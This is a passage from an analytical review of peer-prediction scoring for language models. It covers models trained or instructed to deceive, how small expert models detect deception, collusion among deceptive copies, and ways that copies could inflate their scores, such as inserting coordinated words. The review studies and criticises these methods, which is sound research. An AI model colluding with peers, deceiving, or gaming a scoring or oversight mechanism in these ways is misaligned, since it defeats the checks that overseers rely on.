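Qiu and colleagues adapted their first theorem from a 2023 result by Schoenebeck and Yu. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest because the logarithmic scoring rule is proper, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher score because misreporting can't raise mutual information. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but they give participants a score of zero.

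The theorem states that the experts also get their highest payoff of any equilibrium when everyone is honest, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert earns the logarithms of the two probabilities it gave to the target's answer, one with the source's answer and one without it. In the example, the expert earns −0.90 on average if everyone is honest. If all participants always answer 3, the expert can predict them with certainty and earns 0, the highest possible payoff. The experiments didn't reward the experts, but the slides mention training all three roles together as future work. An expert that could influence the participants would then gain by making them predictable.

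The second theorem lets beliefs differ. It assumes that participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population of possible priors, and it limits both how strongly answers can depend on one another (I₀) and how far two agents' probabilities can differ (L₀). Honesty is then an equilibrium up to a possible gain of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of experts and the number of participants are both at least

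$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible answers. With more agents, a lie designed for one agent's unusual beliefs is less likely to pay.

If a question has four options and every agent always gives each option a probability of at least 1%, I₀ and L₀ can each be about 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. (The proof refers to a term with ε² in the denominator where the theorem has ε, which would make the requirement much larger.) The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though it may work for other reasons.

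*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) allows for different priors in another way. It assumes that the designer knows what each type of agent believes, and uses peer prediction to elicit agents' capabilities and preferences as well as their information. People could not use the original rule of Miller and colleagues because it required the same kind of knowledge.

### Training on the scores

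In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its truthfulness without using any correct answers.

1. They collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and removed the answer options, so that models had to write out their answers.
2. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question. One had instructions to deceive.
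3. SmolLM-135M, a model with 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers as the only expert.
4. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, which gave them 120,000 pairs.
5. They trained the deceptive model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The experiment kept half of the questions for testing and used the correct answers only to measure the result. The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than training on grades from a judge model, even when the judge was the 7B Mistral model.

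The result is striking for such a small expert, but the task was easier than it may appear. The original Llama model could already answer many of the questions correctly, so training the deceptive version had to restore old behaviour rather than teach new facts. The same training had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive. Three of the four copies that produced the answers were also honest, so an expert that gave the lowest score to the answer that differed from the others would usually have identified the deceptive copy.

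Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the scores are robust to optimisation. But they calculated the scores before training and didn't update them as the model changed, so the model had no chance to find answers that fool the expert.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar score in a different way. Three small models answer a maths question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier answer gets a score r for how much it helps the model that wrote it predict the reference. That model then trains on its own answer with a weight of

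$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r/3}}$$

Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average over three sets of maths questions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues report similar gains for models with up to 8 billion parameters and say that neither ordinary self-training nor majority voting explains them.

However, the role of the score is puzzling. An answer with r = −3 gets a weight of 0.73, and one with r = 3 gets 0.27. The researchers say that the larger update moves a model towards the group's answer, but the published formula makes the model's own answer more likely, so it reinforces the least informative answers most. The gains may come from other parts of the method, such as letting models see one another's answers during training, so they are weak evidence that peer prediction scores make good rewards.

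### Why a weaker expert can work better

To test how well the scores detect deception, Qiu and colleagues gave honest and deceptive instructions to copies of the same model. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. The 405B model mentioned in the abstract appears only in a test that ranked honest models of different sizes. The scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, and still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times its size. A model acting as judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

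Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and learns little from an informant. A weak juror depends on the informant, so honest information helps more and false information does more harm.

Another possible reason lies in the prompt, which shows the expert three earlier questions, with the answers of both source and target, before each prediction. A capable expert might notice from these that the source usually lies and allow for it, so that a lie scores as high as the truth. A weak expert may believe the lie.

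The results don't follow a simple trend, however. The next table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy of the same model:

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

The 3B expert did worse than chance, and the 7B expert from the same family did nearly as well as the small ones. With only two participants, a consistent expert would have produced a tie on every question. These differences must therefore come from something outside the theory, such as inconsistent probabilities. (As printed, the plain version of the algorithm also scores each answer against itself, which the proofs leave out.)

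To address the objection that instructing a model to deceive is artificial, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. They again found that weaker experts did better. Giving the judge model several graded examples didn't change the comparison much. They estimate that scoring two 8B models on all the questions takes 20–80 hours of processor time, compared with 10–30 hours for a judge.

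### Scores and correct answers

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predict correctness. The participants in this test had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency between answers | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
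| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was the best of the three methods with the smallest models. With a 7B expert, it gave higher scores to wrong answers on average, and a 7B judge produced the best result in the table. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* found that the size of the scoring model makes little difference.

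Qiu and colleagues reply that the correlations are low because correctness has only two values, and that they would be low even if the scores separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Having only two values does lower the correlation, but not enough to explain these figures. If half the answers are correct and the scores follow a normal distribution, perfect separation gives a correlation of about 0.80. This effect also can't explain why the correlation is negative for the larger experts.

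They consider averages over subject areas more informative. In the test with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. It varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
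| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These correlations combine results for three models, so they partly reflect larger models having both higher scores and higher accuracy. They are weaker evidence of whether the scores can pick out the right answer to a given question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method works better in scientific subjects because models' priors differ less there.

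The length of the answers may also matter. Qiu and colleagues score the whole written answer, most of which is reasoning. Two solutions to an equation are likely to share many steps, while two answers to a general-knowledge question may share little except the fact itself or a popular misconception about it.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by comparing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible because changing the expert can reverse the sign of the correlation, but it means the method still needs some verified answers. The test questions also have to resemble those the center can't check, since an expert that works for mathematics may fail for general knowledge.

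### Collusion and shared errors

The symmetry of the scores helps to explain what happens when several participants deceive. Let HH be the average score between two honest answers, HD between an honest and a deceptive one, and DD between two deceptive ones. With four participants and a consistent expert, the totals are:

| Deceptive participants | Honest participant's total | Deceptive participant's total | Honest participant scores more if |
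|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2HH + HD | 3HD | HH > HD |
| 2 | HH + 2HD | 2HD + DD | HH > DD |
| 3 | 3HD | HD + 2DD | HD > DD |

A single liar scores lower than the honest participants if honest answers predict one another better than they predict lies. Once half of the participants lie, which group scores higher depends on how similar the lies are. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so independent liars should agree less than honest participants. But copies of one model given the same instructions to deceive may well invent the same falsehoods.

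Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. In that test, a copy generally did better by being honest than by switching to deception, even when most others were deceptive.

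Qiu and colleagues also used three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, to check that the method doesn't simply reward similarity to an honest majority. Weaker experts again detected deception better. This is a better test than the one with four copies, because the deceptive models were less likely to tell the same lies. It doesn't cover models that deliberately coordinate their answers, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to participants who deceive alone.

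Models can also agree on a mistake without any deception. If all the other models believe that the circle rotates three times, a participant earns 0.12 by arguing for 3 and −0.69 by arguing for 4. Training on these scores would teach a model that knows the right answer to give the wrong one. Adding more copies of the same model wouldn't help, since they would make the same mistake.

Voting has a similar weakness. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024), which applies Condorcet's jury theorem to language models, warns that a majority vote shouldn't be expected to beat the best single classifier if errors aren't independent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that having one model check another's answers helps less when the two models are similar. Using different models should therefore help, but models from different companies may still have learned the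 same misconceptions from the same websites.

### From an equilibrium to a training reward

Qiu and colleagues argue that training on these scores should lead models to give honest and informative answers, because all of them answering honestly is an equilibrium. But training may not reach this equilibrium, especially if the model starts out deceptive and its peers are deceptive too.

Training copies of one model also changes all of them at once, so it matters whether they could all earn more by changing together. The first theorem rules this out, but only for an expert that shares the participants' knowledge and understands how they choose their answers, a condition that a weak expert doesn't meet.

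Suppose the copies learn to add 50 words to every answer, chosen by some rule from the wording of the question. Without the rule, the expert gives each word a probability of 1 in 1,000. Given the source's answer, which contains the same words, it can predict them almost perfectly in the target's answer. This adds about 50 × ln 1,000 ≈ 345 to the score, however the copies answer the question. Annotators who label scans by file number exploit the same kind of weakness. A stronger expert might infer the rule, so the weakness that helps an expert penalize lies could also make it easier to exploit. Qiu and colleagues calculated the scores only once, so the training experiment couldn't reveal this problem.

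Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers from different participants. The theorems cover only the choice between answers that the same participant could give while its peers stay honest. They don't guarantee that the better of two participants' answers will score higher, so support for this training method comes from experiments.

Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In the deception tests, the largest participant was 200 times the size of the expert, but it was still a 27B model, which is weak by 2026 standards. The ratio of parameters may not predict how well the method would work with a model that knows things no person or other model knows.

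Even if everyone is honest, the rule gives participants no incentive to report information that only they have, because it doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, and including people, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that has a piece of information. They propose the same remedy for collusion, but describe both measures as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".
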